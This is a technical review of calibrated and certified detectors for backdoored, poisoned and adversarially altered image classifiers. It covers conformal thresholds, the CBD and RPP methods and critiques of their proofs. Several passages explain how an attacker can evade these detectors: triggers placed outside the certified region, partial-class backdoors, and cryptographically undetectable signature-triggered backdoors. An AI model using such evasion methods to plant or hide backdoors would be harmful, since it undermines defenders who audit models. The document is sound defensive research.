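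For the kth-largest score, the last column gives the binomial probability that at most k − 1 of the n calibration cases fall in the top share α of harmless cases. Vovk gives this exact version and a simpler one, which sets the nominal rate √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the target. The simpler version uses the data less efficiently. With n = 999, δ = 0.05 and a 5% target, it permits a nominal rate of 1.1%, while the exact calculation permits 3.9%.

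Statisticians reached the same rule through Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while limiting the other. For a detector, that means missing as few attacks as possible while keeping the false positive rate at or below α. Tong, Feng and Li introduced an "umbrella algorithm" for this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). It sorts the scores of held-out harmless cases, computes the probability that using each score as the threshold would break the limit, and picks the lowest score for which that probability is at most δ. The version in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets both α and δ to 10% by default, so a user who keeps these settings accepts up to a 10% chance of exceeding a fairly generous limit.

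Tong, Feng and Li also simulated the naive method, which holds the measured false alarm rate at or below α, and found that it does not keep the true rate within that limit. For example, if five of 100 harmless cases exceed the chosen threshold, there is a 62% probability that the threshold's true false alarm rate is above 5%.

Both kinds of guarantee need a minimum number of calibration cases. The highest threshold that the data can supply is the largest calibration score, and if that one is too risky, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) observes, all the lower ones are too. This gives the following minimum sizes:

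| Limit on the false positive rate | Cases needed for a marginal guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence in the threshold in use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The stronger guarantee needs about three times as many cases. At a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the exact binomial calculation gives 299. Luo and colleagues estimate about 15,000 because they use a general inequality that is crude for low error rates, in which the number of cases grows with the square of 1/α. They are right that the gap matters when data are scarce, for example when only 30 examples are available to support a limit of 5%.

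So far the operator has fixed α in advance. An operator who chooses which limit to claim after seeing the scores needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues provide one with a correction that raises every p-value. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046.

They measured how much detection the correction loses on public data sets, using an isolation forest (a standard method for finding unusual cases) as the score. The target was for at most 20% of alarms to be false. On credit card fraud, the detector found 68% of the abnormal cases with ordinary conformal p-values and 61% with the corrected ones. On a collection of handwritten digits, with only about 1,100 calibration cases, the share of abnormal cases found fell from 42% to 10%. The ordinary p-values met the 20%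 target on average for most of the data sets, but on the digits, one calibration set in ten led to more than 26% of alarms being false. The correction lowered that figure to 17%.

Holding back hundreds of harmless cases for calibration leaves fewer for training, so an operator may want to calibrate on reused training cases instead. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) noted that researchers had until then proved this kind of finite-sample guarantee only for calibration on held-out cases.

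### Checking a threshold that already exists

Often the threshold is already fixed because a vendor chose it or an earlier version of the system used it. The operator can then run the detector on n fresh harmless cases, count the false alarms and calculate an upper bound on the false positive rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the largest rate at which the probability of that many false alarms or fewer is at least δ. If there are no false alarms, the bound is the r that solves (1 − r)ⁿ = δ. With n = 300 and δ = 0.05, r is 0.99%, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most about 1%. With one false alarm in 300 the bound is 1.6%, and with three it is 2.6%.

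This calculation uses the same binomial probabilities as the table of thresholds above, a similarity Vovk notes. The conformal version starts from the desired rate and finds a threshold, whereas Clopper-Pearson starts from a threshold and the number of errors observed. Vovk adds that several researchers have found the simple hold-out bound surprisingly hard to improve on.

The bound is reliable only if the detector and threshold were chosen without looking at the results used to compute it. Suppose a developer tries 20 detectors on the same 300 harmless cases. Each detector has a true false positive rate of 1%, and their false alarms are independent. Each has a 4.9% chance of raising no alarms, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 raises none. If the developer picks a detector that raised none and reports that its false positive rate is at most 0.99%, the claim is false and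 the stated 95% confidence is no longer valid. The developer can avoid this by choosing the detector on one set of harmless cases and computing the bound on another.

### How low the limit can go

With n calibration cases, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is the value when a new case scores higher than all of them. With 99 calibration cases the minimum is 0.01, however far the new case scores above the others. If the operator sets α = 0.005, the detector never raises an alarm, so it misses every attack.

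Randomising the decision recovers only part of the loss. The operator could sound the alarm on half of the cases that outscore all 99, chosen by coin toss, and keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. But even if every attack outscored all 99, the operator would catch only half of them. Luo and colleagues prove the general form of this limit for warning systems that rely only on the ranking of scores. Applied to false alarms, their result implies that such a detector misses at least a share 1 − (n + 1)α of attacks.

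Bates and colleagues see this limitation as a consequence of assuming so little. A method that assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution cannot estimate how rare a score beyond the largest calibration score would be. Someone with a trustworthy model of the harmless scores could extrapolate and make stronger statements, but those statements would depend on the model being right.

The floor of 1/(n + 1) on α is inconvenient when the operator makes many decisions together. To scan 1,000 harmless files with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the simplest method is to divide the 5% by 1,000 and use α = 0.00005 for each file, which requires at least 19,999 calibration cases. The floor is a more serious problem when calibration cases are hard to produce. Detectors that look for backdoors in whole models need a separately trained clean model for each case, so they tend to work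 with small n. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses the largest clean score as the threshold for its detector of tampered models, which is a conformal rule with α = 1/(n + 1). With six clean models, the nominal false alarm rate would be 14%.

### A valid bound on a useless detector

The ranking argument does not depend on high scores indicating attacks, so the false alarm bound holds even for a detector that ignores its input and assigns scores at random. The scores of harmless cases are still exchangeable, but attacks set off the alarm no more often than harmless cases do. The bound also holds for a score that ranks attacks below harmless cases, which performs even worse.

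Developers of these methods rightly present it as a strength that the bound holds for any score, because an operator can then calibrate a neural network that nobody understands. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that extends Neyman-Pearson thresholds to several ordered classes, emphasises that the error control holds whatever form the scoring functions take. But for the same reason, the bound gives no evidence that the detector works. In tests by Bates and colleagues, the isolation forest found almost none of the abnormal cases in the ALOI collection, while the share of false alarms stayed well within its limit.

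Luo and colleagues used conformal calibration to limit missed warnings instead of false alarms. Their system warns when a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. Because they wanted to limit the share of failures that occur without a warning, they calibrated the system on past failures. The score was a neural network's estimate of the probability that the grasp would succeed. With a limit of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false warnings on 11% of successful grasps. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% of failures and gave false warnings on 4% of successful grasps.

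They then mixed random noise into the score. As the share of noise grew, false warnings became more frequent, but missed warnings stayed within their limit, even when the score was nothing but noise. At that point, the false warning rate was between 90% and 95%. Chance alone predicts these figures, since a system that cannot tell failures from successes has to warn on 95% of all grasps to miss only 5% of the failures. Similarly, a security detector that cannot tell attacks from benign activity and has a 5% limit on false alarms would miss 95% of attacks.

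Calibration that limits one type of error leaves the other uncontrolled, even with a good score. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the ranking argument to two camera-based fire detectors, again with a limit on misses. At the usual fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Calibrated thresholds brought both miss rates to the 5% target, with false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the detector and on how the software combined its findings into one score. With a 1% target, false alarms rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Calibration kept misses at the target each time, but the false alarm rates could be found only by testing on labelled images.

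Attackers adapt to a detector, unlike fires, so security applications usually calibrate on harmless cases and bound false alarms instead. Attackers can't change the scores of other people's harmless files by altering their own inputs, so the false alarm guarantee holds under any attack that leaves the calibration data and the detector unchanged.

The formula for p(x) uses only scores from harmless cases, and the proof assumes that the new case is harmless too. The bound on false alarms therefore still holds if an attacker learns to push every malicious file below the threshold, even though the true positive rate falls to zero.

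## A certified backdoor detector, step by step

A conformal threshold limits false alarms, but a detector also needs some assurance about the attacks it catches. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) prove that their detector, which inspects image classifiers for backdoors before use, flags any backdoor that meets a stated condition. They also bound its false positive rate and call it the first certified backdoor detector.

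The defender has received a classifier from somebody else, perhaps inside an app, and has a small set of clean, labelled images, but has neither the training data nor any image containing the trigger. The attacker may have controlled the whole training process, whereas earlier certified defences against backdoors required the defender to control it. Xiang and colleagues consider only backdoors with a single trigger, which makes the classifier assign images of every class to one target class.

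### A score based on noisy copies

A practical trigger has to work despite camera noise, blurring and similar disturbances, so a backdoored model usually predicts the target class even when a triggered image is noisy. If the trigger is also small, the triggered image is close to the original, so some noisy copies of the original fall in the region where the model predicts the target class. This happens for images of every class, which biases the model's predictions on noisy images towards the target class.

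CBD measures this lean. The defender picks one correctly classified image from each of the K classes, makes 1,024 copies of each and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every copy. For each image, the defender records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class, then averages these shares over the K images. The largest average is the **local dominant probability** (LDP), which lies between 1/K and 1. Here is an invented backdoored model with four classes, of which class 4 is the target:

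| Original image | Copies assigned to class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Class 2 | 5% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Class 3 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Class 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| Average | 16% | 16% | 16% | 51% |

The LDP is 0.51. A clean model whose errors under noise were spread evenly over the other classes would have an LDP of 0.25, the minimum for four classes.

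With very little noise, every copy keeps its original label and the LDP is close to 1/K whether or not the model has a backdoor. With too much, even a clean model may assign nearly all copies to one class. Xiang and colleagues increase σ until their own clean models correctly label fewer than 10% of the noisy copies on average. This gave σ = 1.15 for GTSRB (German traffic signs), 0.39 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 1.14 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ for GTSRB and CIFAR-10 is larger than a pixel's whole range.

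A model might also lean towards one class because its training data contained more examples of that class. To test this, Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean SVHN models on 3,000 images of each digit and another 20 with 4,400 extra images of one digit. The mean LDPs were 0.445 and 0.429, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so imbalance of this size did not make clean models look backdoored.

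### Shadow models and the alarm rule

To calibrate this detector, the defender trains N clean "shadow models", with the same architecture as the suspect model, on the small set of clean images and computes the LDP of each. Xiang and colleagues used 100 shadow models for each of the three data sets above and 50 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Training one shadow model on one graphics card took 31 to 45 seconds for the smaller data sets but 41 minutes for TinyImageNet, so all 50 TinyImageNet models took about 34 hours.

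Because shadow models learn from so little data, some of them have very high LDPs. These raise the threshold and make the detector miss backdoors. Xiang and colleagues therefore allow the defender to treat the m highest LDPs as outliers. If c shadow models have a lower LDP than the suspect model, the adjusted p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + min(c, N − m)) / (N − m + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm when q ≤ α. With N = 100, m = 0 and α = 0.05, the suspect model sets off the alarm when its LDP exceeds the sixth-highest shadow LDP. With m = 20, it only has to exceed the 25th-highest.

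Even when m is 0, this formula differs from the ordinary conformal p-value because it leaves out the 1 that counts the new case. With 100 shadow models, an exchangeable clean model therefore causes a false alarm 5.9% of the time instead of at most 5%. The omission also lets the p-value reach 0. With ten shadow models, the ordinary p-value can't fall below 1/11, so a conformal rule at 5% could never raise an alarm. CBD raises one whenever the suspect model scores higher than all ten, which an exchangeable clean model would do one time in 11.

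### Which triggers the proof covers

The detection theorem depends on two properties of the backdoor, both measured on the K chosen images. The trigger size Δ is the largest L2 norm of the change that the trigger makes to any of them. The trigger robustness π describes how well the trigger survives noise. To find it, one adds the trigger to each image, then noise, and records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the target class. The smallest of the K shares is π. If t is the LDP above which the detector raises an alarm, the alarm is certain when

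Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

The proof uses the same worst-case argument as randomized smoothing, but applies it backwards, from the triggered image to the original. Around each triggered image, the classifier assigns at least a share π of the noisy copies to the target class. Removing the trigger moves the image by at most Δ, which cannot reduce that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). This lower bound holds for each of the K images, so it also holds for their average. The LDP is the largest such average across all classes, so it is at least as high as the bound and exceeds t whenever the bound does.

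With σ = 1.14 and an illustrative threshold of 0.4, the condition gives:

| Trigger robustness π | Triggers certain to be detected |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | up to size 2.94 |
| 0.9 | up to size 1.75 |
| 0.6 | up to size 0.58 |
| 0.3 | none |

For example, if a trigger has size 1 and robustness 0.9, the model assigns at least 66% of the noisy copies of the original images to the target class, well above the threshold. If the robustness is 0.3, the model assigns too few noisy copies to the target class even for some of the triggered images, so the proof gives no guarantee.

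The certified region is the set of size and robustness pairs that meet the condition. Smaller and more robust triggers fall inside it more easily, so an attacker can leave it by making the trigger larger or more fragile. Xiang and colleagues reply that simpler detectors, including a person looking at the image, may easily reveal a very large trigger. This reply is weak for small patches, because the L2 norm measures visibility poorly. Changing all 12 numbers in a 2 by 2 pixel patch by the full range gives a norm of 3.46, while changing all 3,072 numbers in a small image by three steps out of 255 gives a norm of only 0.65.

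An attacker could also try to evade the detector by attacking only some classes. GTSRB has 43 classes, and the backdoor with yellow squares on stop signs might affect only one of them. Since π is the minimum over images of all 43, it would be close to zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The LDP would hardly rise either. Even if every noisy copy of the stop sign were classified as the target class, the average for that class would increase by at most 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues exclude such backdoors by counting a backdoor as successful only if the trigger works on any image.

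Whether a particular backdoor lies in the certified region depends on its trigger and target class. Xiang and colleagues could check this in their experiments because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so if the detector raises no alarm, the defender can't tell whether the model has no backdoor or one outside the region. In the example above, the defender can still rule out any backdoor with a robustness of at least 0.9 and a trigger smaller than 1.75.

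Reporting the LDP itself would allow a stronger conclusion, because the proof also works with the model's actual LDP in place of t. If the LDP is 0.2, any backdoor with a robustness of 0.9 must have a trigger of at least 2.42. These conclusions assume an exact LDP, but the detector estimates it from random noise. With ten classes and 1,024 copies of each image, the standard error is at most about half a percentage point, so the estimation error matters only for triggers very near the edge of the region.

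### Certified and measured detection

To see how much the certified region covers, Xiang and colleagues planted 50 backdoors for each data set, with randomly generated triggers of size at most 0.75. On a small colour image, that allows a change of about three and a half steps out of 255 to every number. The certified true positive rate is the share of these 50 attacks that fell inside the region:

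| Data set | Certified true positive rate | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The detector caught every attack inside the region, as the theorem requires. The measured rates also include attacks it caught without a guarantee, such as 16 of the 50 attacks on TinyImageNet.

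Two choices by Xiang and colleagues probably make the results look better than an operator could expect. The table shows the best certified rates over all the noise levels and outlier settings they tried, but an operator has to choose these settings in advance. They also discarded and regenerated any attack that succeeded on less than 90% of triggered images or lowered accuracy on clean images by more than two percentage points. This is reasonable, since a failed backdoor does little harm, but it favours triggers that the model has learned well, which tend to be more robust.

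With triggers of size between 0.75 and 1.5, the best certified rate fell to 68% on GTSRB, 76% on SVHN and 28% on TinyImageNet, but rose to 100% on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues noticed that larger triggers were sometimes more robust there, possibly because the images' own features interfere less with learning them.

The certified rate depends heavily on the kind of attack. Xiang and colleagues also tested three established triggers, with 20 backdoored models for each combination of trigger and data set. BadNet is a small noisy patch, the chessboard trigger is a faint pattern over the image, and Blend mixes a noisy pattern into the whole image. With 20 of 100 shadow models removed as outliers, the certified rates, followed by the measured rates in brackets, were:

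| Data set | BadNet | Chessboard | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 15% (90%) | 85% (95%) | 35% (95%) |
| SVHN | 65% (95%) | 100% (100%) | 80% (90%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% (75%) | 100% (100%) | 40% (60%) |

On GTSRB, the same detector with the same settings has a certified rate of 85% against one trigger and 15% against the BadNet trigger. Xiang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the BadNet trigger's size. The detector still caught 90% of the BadNet models, but most of those detections were not guaranteed. These percentages are shares of the attacks the researchers sampled. An attacker who knows about CBD can always choose a trigger outside the certified region, so the certified rate against that attacker would be zero.

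LDP appears to be a good score in its own right. Xiang and colleagues compared it with two uncertified detectors, K-Arm and MNTD, without using conformal calibration. They set each detector's threshold to allow 5% false positives on the tested clean models. On average over the nine combinations, LDP detected 89.4% of the backdoored models, compared with 82.8% for K-Arm and 35.6% for MNTD.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that CBD can neither detect nor certify WaNet, an established attack that warps each image slightly. WaNet's trigger differs from image to image, and the model's response to it does not survive noise. They suggest disabling the attack during use by classifying 1,024 noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote. In tests on GTSRB and SVHN, a small amount of noise quickly lowered WaNet's success rate while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. They see certified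 training methods, which stop a model from learning a trigger, as the complement to certified detection. They hope that the two will eventually cover all backdoors, with each one either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable during training. Their theorem doesn't prove that every backdoor falls into one of these two groups, and a defender who receives a finished model from somebody else can't control its training.

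### The price of removing outliers

The false positive theorem adjusts the Beta distribution that governs any conformal threshold to account for the removed shadow models. Let l be α(N − m + 1) rounded down. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance that the realised false positive rate exceeds any given value is at most the chance that a random number from Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l) exceeds that value.

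With 100 shadow models, 20 removed and α = 0.05, l is 4 and the distribution is Beta(25, 76). Its mean is 24.8%, and one calibration set in 20 could lead to a rate above 32%. A user who takes α to be the nominal false positive rate would expect 5%. Removing outliers improves detection, but the bound becomes much weaker:

| Shadow models removed, of 100 | Alarm when LDP exceeds the | Mean of the bound | Measured false positives, CIFAR-10 | Measured detection, average of nine tests |
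|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6th-highest | 5.9% | 0% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 15th-highest | 14.9% | 20% | 86.1% |
| 20 | 25th-highest | 24.8% | 25% | 88.9% |

The measured rate of 25% on CIFAR-10 is about what the bound allows on average. On GTSRB and SVHN, the detector raised no false alarms at any of the three settings.

If the defender always removes 20% of the shadow models, the bound approaches 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%, as the number of models grows, so training more of them would not bring it down to 5%. The defender has to remove a smaller share. Xiang and colleagues suggest a simple statistical test for deciding how many to remove, and on CIFAR-10 it identifies only one shadow model in 100 as an outlier. The mean of the bound would then be 6.9%.

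The theorem also assumes that shadow models tend to have higher LDPs than the clean models a defender will inspect. For every value v, a shadow model must be at least as likely as an inspected clean model to have an LDP above v, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Xiang and colleagues expect this because shadow models are trained on little data and so place the boundaries between classes less accurately. They prove for a simple two-class case that moving the boundary further from the best position raises the expected LDP. They also found this pattern on all four data sets when they compared the LDPs of shadow models and fully trained clean models.

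When the assumption holds by a wide margin, the measured false positive rate can be far below the bound. In one test, Xiang and colleagues trained the shadow models on only 100 images per class and removed 40 of the 100 models. The mean of the bound is then 44%, but the measured rates were 0%, 0% and 5%. The assumption can also fail if a supplier trains a clean model in an unusual way that gives it a higher LDP than the shadow models, just as a slower learning rate caused false alarms in the detector of tampered models described earlier. The theorem would then provide no bound for that supplier's models.

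Xiang and colleagues checked the bound on GTSRB. They trained 300 shadow models, drew 25, 50 or 100 of them for calibration and measured the false positive rate on the rest. They repeated the draw and measurement 500 times, and the results stayed within the bound. The test confirms the calculation but can't confirm the assumption about other clean models, because the inspected models were also shadow models.

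They also report that ten shadow models detect about as many backdoors as 100. Most of their measured rates support this, but using only ten weakens the guarantee on false positives. With ten shadow models and two removed, the bound on the false positive rate follows a Beta(3, 8) distribution, which has a mean of 27%, and one calibration set in 20 could lead to a false positive rate above 51%.

### Checking inputs instead of models

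In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues applied conformal calibration to individual inputs in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*. They assumed that the defender already has a backdoored model, cannot change it, and wants to stop triggered inputs as they arrive. Their framework, Conformal Backdoor Detection, shares its abbreviation with CBD. It accepts any score and sets the threshold from the scores of clean inputs, 1,000 by default.

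Xian and colleagues' theorem gives a calibration-conditional guarantee for a limit α with confidence 1 − δ. To get it, they let a share of only α − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the n clean inputs score above the threshold. For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, that share is 0.7%, or seven inputs, while the exact binomial calculation would allow more than five times as many. For a limit of 1%, the theorem requires about 18,400 clean inputs, compared with 299 for the exact calculation.

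Xian and colleagues provide no counterpart to the certified region. They state that nobody can prove anything about the detection rate without some assumption about the distribution of triggered inputs, which the defender doesn't know. They derive the best possible detector for the case where the distributions of clean and triggered inputs are both known, and use it as a model for a practical score based on the network's internal activations.

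In tests against 14 attacks, the certified detector's reported AUROC was up to 300% higher than that of STRIP, a detector that overlays an input on clean images and raises an alarm if the predictions barely vary. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, a gain that large implies that STRIP scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank triggered inputs below clean ones. The comparison shows how badly a good detector can fail against attacks designed to evade it, but it is weaker evidence of how well the new detector performs.

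In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) claim guarantees on both false alarms and missed detections for a detector that searches training data for poisoned images. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. The detector then adds random noise to each image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three values to get the image's score. A learned trigger keeps the model's answer stable, so the detector flags images with unusually low scores. The defender sets the threshold for flagging using a separate set of 100 clean images.

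The false positive theorem in *RPP* is stronger than its proof supports. It bounds the false positive rate for the calibration set in use by α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6% for n = 100 and α = 0.05. But the proof relies on the new image being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which holds only on average over calibration sets. The bound is therefore correct as a marginal guarantee, meaning for the average rate over calibration sets, but the rate for a particular set can exceed it. Later in the same proof, this rate is given a Beta distribution, which is inconsistent with it always staying below 6%. For the threshold in *RPP*, the sixth-lowest of 100 scores, the rate follows Beta(6, 95) and has a 44% chance of exceeding 6%.

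However, chance variation between calibration sets cannot explain their measured false positive rates. These reached 23.9% on SVHN, 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet, while a rate above 20% has a probability of about one in 50,000 under Beta(6, 95). The clean images under inspection must therefore have differed systematically from the calibration images. One likely reason is class imbalance, the main subject of *RPP*. When Lin and colleagues used calibration sets with the same imbalance as the training data, the highest rate across these three data sets and ImageNet10 was 13.7%. Another possible reason is that the preliminary model had been trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. Models tend to be more stable on images they were trained on, and this detector treats stability as suspicious.

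The detection theorem in *RPP* has a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues claim that the detector is certain to flag an image if the trigger is larger than a certain size R, whereas CBD's guarantee covers triggers below a certain size. Their proof gives a lower bound on the score that depends on the trigger. But the detector flags low scores, so a guarantee of detection requires an upper bound. The argument instead establishes the converse, that if the detector flags a triggered image, the trigger has size at least R, so triggers smaller than R escape detection.

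The certification results in *RPP* also appear to be ordinary measured detection rates, though they are still informative. On balanced CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98.5% of images with the BadNet trigger, with 5.9% false positives. Lin and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the method, uses a trigger smaller than 0.8 and compensates by poisoning 10% of the training data. The detector caught 99.7% of images with this trigger when the classes were balanced, but only 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

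### Comparing a suspect data set with a clean one

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender has a version of the data known to be clean. This could be the case if an online source was trustworthy at first but somebody may have tampered with it later. CBD is designed for defenders without such a version.

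The Conformal Separability Test trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data. Each model gives an image a conformal p-value for every possible label, which is low if the label fits the image badly compared with the other data. The test keeps the lower of the two p-values for each label, then takes the highest of these. It flags the image if the result is at most ε, which means that no label has a p-value above ε under both models. Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "ship", and the clean model gives an image p-values of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.01 for "ship", while the other model gives 0.02 and 0.7. The lower values are 0.02 and 0.01, so the result is 0.02, and the test flags the image at ε = 0.05.

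Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that effective poisoning is always detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. They call an attack effective on an image if the attacker's label is unacceptable under the clean model and the only acceptable label under the poisoned one. No label is then acceptable under both models, which is the condition the test checks for, so detection follows almost directly from the definition.

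They also bound the probability that the test flags an image when nothing is wrong. Their bound is 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% at ε = 0.05, if the two data sets are independent and the image is exchangeable with each. But the proof requires independence between two sequences that both contain the tested image, which is impossible in any realistic case. The bound needs only a small correction. Each model rejects the image's true label with probability at most ε, so both accept it with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which gives a bound of 2ε, or 10%.

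An attack can succeed in the ordinary sense without meeting their definition. When they poisoned 1% of the training images with a small patch, the attack succeeded almost every time. At ε = 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of patched images on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 1.6% and 0%. When they poisoned 0.01% of the GTSRB training images, the patch still fooled the model on 88% of test images, but the test missed 27.5% of patched images. If the two sets of images were similar, at least 15% of patched images both fooled the model and escaped the test.

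The evaluation also included Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly changes training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. With ε = 0.15, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) seems to rule out certified backdoor detection. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can find by querying the model. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on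 which the two models differ.

CBD computes the LDP only from the model's outputs on noisy images, so it would almost certainly obtain the same LDP for both models. Then, if CBD doesn't flag the clean model, it doesn't flag the backdoored one either. This is consistent with the detection theorem, which covers only small, robust triggers. Random pixel noise would usually destroy a signature, so such a trigger would have robustness close to zero.

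Together, the two results limit the triggers an undetectable backdoor can use. Suppose σ = 1.14, the threshold is 0.4, the clean model's LDP is below the threshold, and the attacker wants a trigger of size 0.5. For the backdoor to be undetectable, the trigger must survive noise in no more than 57% of the copies of at least one of the K images. If it survived more often on all of them, the LDP would exceed the threshold. An attacker who wants a more robust trigger has to make it larger. A certificate limited to small, robust triggers is consistent with the result of Goldwasser and colleagues. A certificate covering every backdoor would contradict that result if it came from an efficient detector that only queries the model and rarely raises false alarms.

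## Certified detection of altered inputs

A backdoor trigger has to work on any image, and the theorem of Xiang and colleagues depends on that. An adversarial example has to work only once, on the image the attacker submits, so a guarantee about altered inputs must hold image by image. Researchers use the name "certified detection" for four guarantees of this kind:

| Guarantee | What it rules out | A useless system that meets it |
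|---|---|---|
| Every alteration within the budget that changes the label sets off the alarm | Missed attacks | One that alarms on everything |
| Every alarm is a true alarm | False alarms | One that never alarms |
| The original gets its correct label, and every altered version gets that label or an alarm | Wrong labels that pass silently | None that covers more than one class |
| Every altered version keeps the original's label and causes no alarm | Changed labels, and alarms that an attacker provokes | One that gives every image the same label |

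### Refusing every label change

A small alteration cannot move an image far past the boundary between two labels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base a detector on this fact in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The margin of an image is the classifier's highest class score minus its second-highest. Suppose the defender knows that an alteration changes the difference between any two class scores by at most L times its L2 norm. With L = 2 and a budget of ε = 0.3, an attacker can shift any such difference by at most 0.6. An altered image whose label has changed therefore has a margin of at most 0.6, so the detector refuses every image with a margin of 0.6 or less.

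Suppose an original image scores 5.0 for "cat" and 4.8 for "dog", and a permitted alteration can change the difference between two scores by at most Lε = 0.6. An attacker can then put "dog" at most 0.4 ahead of "cat". The altered image's margin is its lead over the runner-up, which can't be larger than its lead over "cat", so the margin is below 0.6 and the detector rejects the image. In general, the margin after a label change is at most Lε minus the original's margin. The detector has no access to the original, so its threshold must cover an original margin of zero, which makes the threshold Lε. If the original's margin is above 0.6, no permitted alteration can change the label.

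This argument holds no matter how the attacker finds the alteration. However, the detector also rejects every harmless image with a margin of 0.6 or less, and this threshold rises in proportion to the budget. The detector may still accept alterations that leave the label unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues define L for the whole list of class scores, so that the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 × L × ε. They tested the rule on SortNet, a network whose design keeps L at 1, using the small CIFAR-10 images. The detector caught every successful attack within the budget, with these false alarms:

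| Budget ε (L2 norm) | Equivalent even change to all 3,072 numbers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 steps of 255 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 steps | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 steps | 95.0% |

At a budget of 1.0, the detector comes close to flagging every input. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that the fully certified detector has false positive rates of 35% to 41% at a budget of 0.5, but their results list those rates for two approximate versions without the full guarantee.

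The researchers also report a large improvement over a simpler rule that refuses an image when SortNet's own certified radius is below ε, which had a false positive rate of 59% at a budget of 0.3. But for a network like this, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, so the two rules are the same inequality. The gap must come from how the researchers implemented the rules, perhaps with different constants. (The constant is 2 instead of √2 when alterations are measured by the largest change to any single number.) If so, the lower false positive rates can be trusted only if the smaller constant is justified.

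### When nobody knows L

For ordinary pretrained networks, the provable values of L are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each image. Their basic detector attacks the received image, taking ten steps within the budget ε to lower the margin, and calculates this estimate from how far the margin falls.

This detector refuses an image exactly when the defender's attack, a short search within ε, finds a point where the current label no longer leads. To see why, let q be the received image's margin and q′ the margin of the same label after the defender's attack, which is negative if another label has overtaken it. The detector refuses the image when q + q′ is at most the estimated threshold. That threshold is always q − q′ because the defender's attack stays within the budget, so the condition reduces to q′ ≤ 0. The detector is therefore closely related to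 A²D, which scores an input by the effort needed to attack it.

The original lies within ε of the altered image and has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a label change, and the detector would need no value of L. A ten-step search may miss the change, in which case the guarantee fails.

Zhang and colleagues report a certified share, the percentage of successful attacks for which the estimate of L was provably large enough. At a budget of 0.1, the basic detector achieved:

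| | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | ImageNet, ordinary attack | ImageNet, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 87.4% |
| Certified share | 76.4% | 9.0% | 20.4% | 2.8% |

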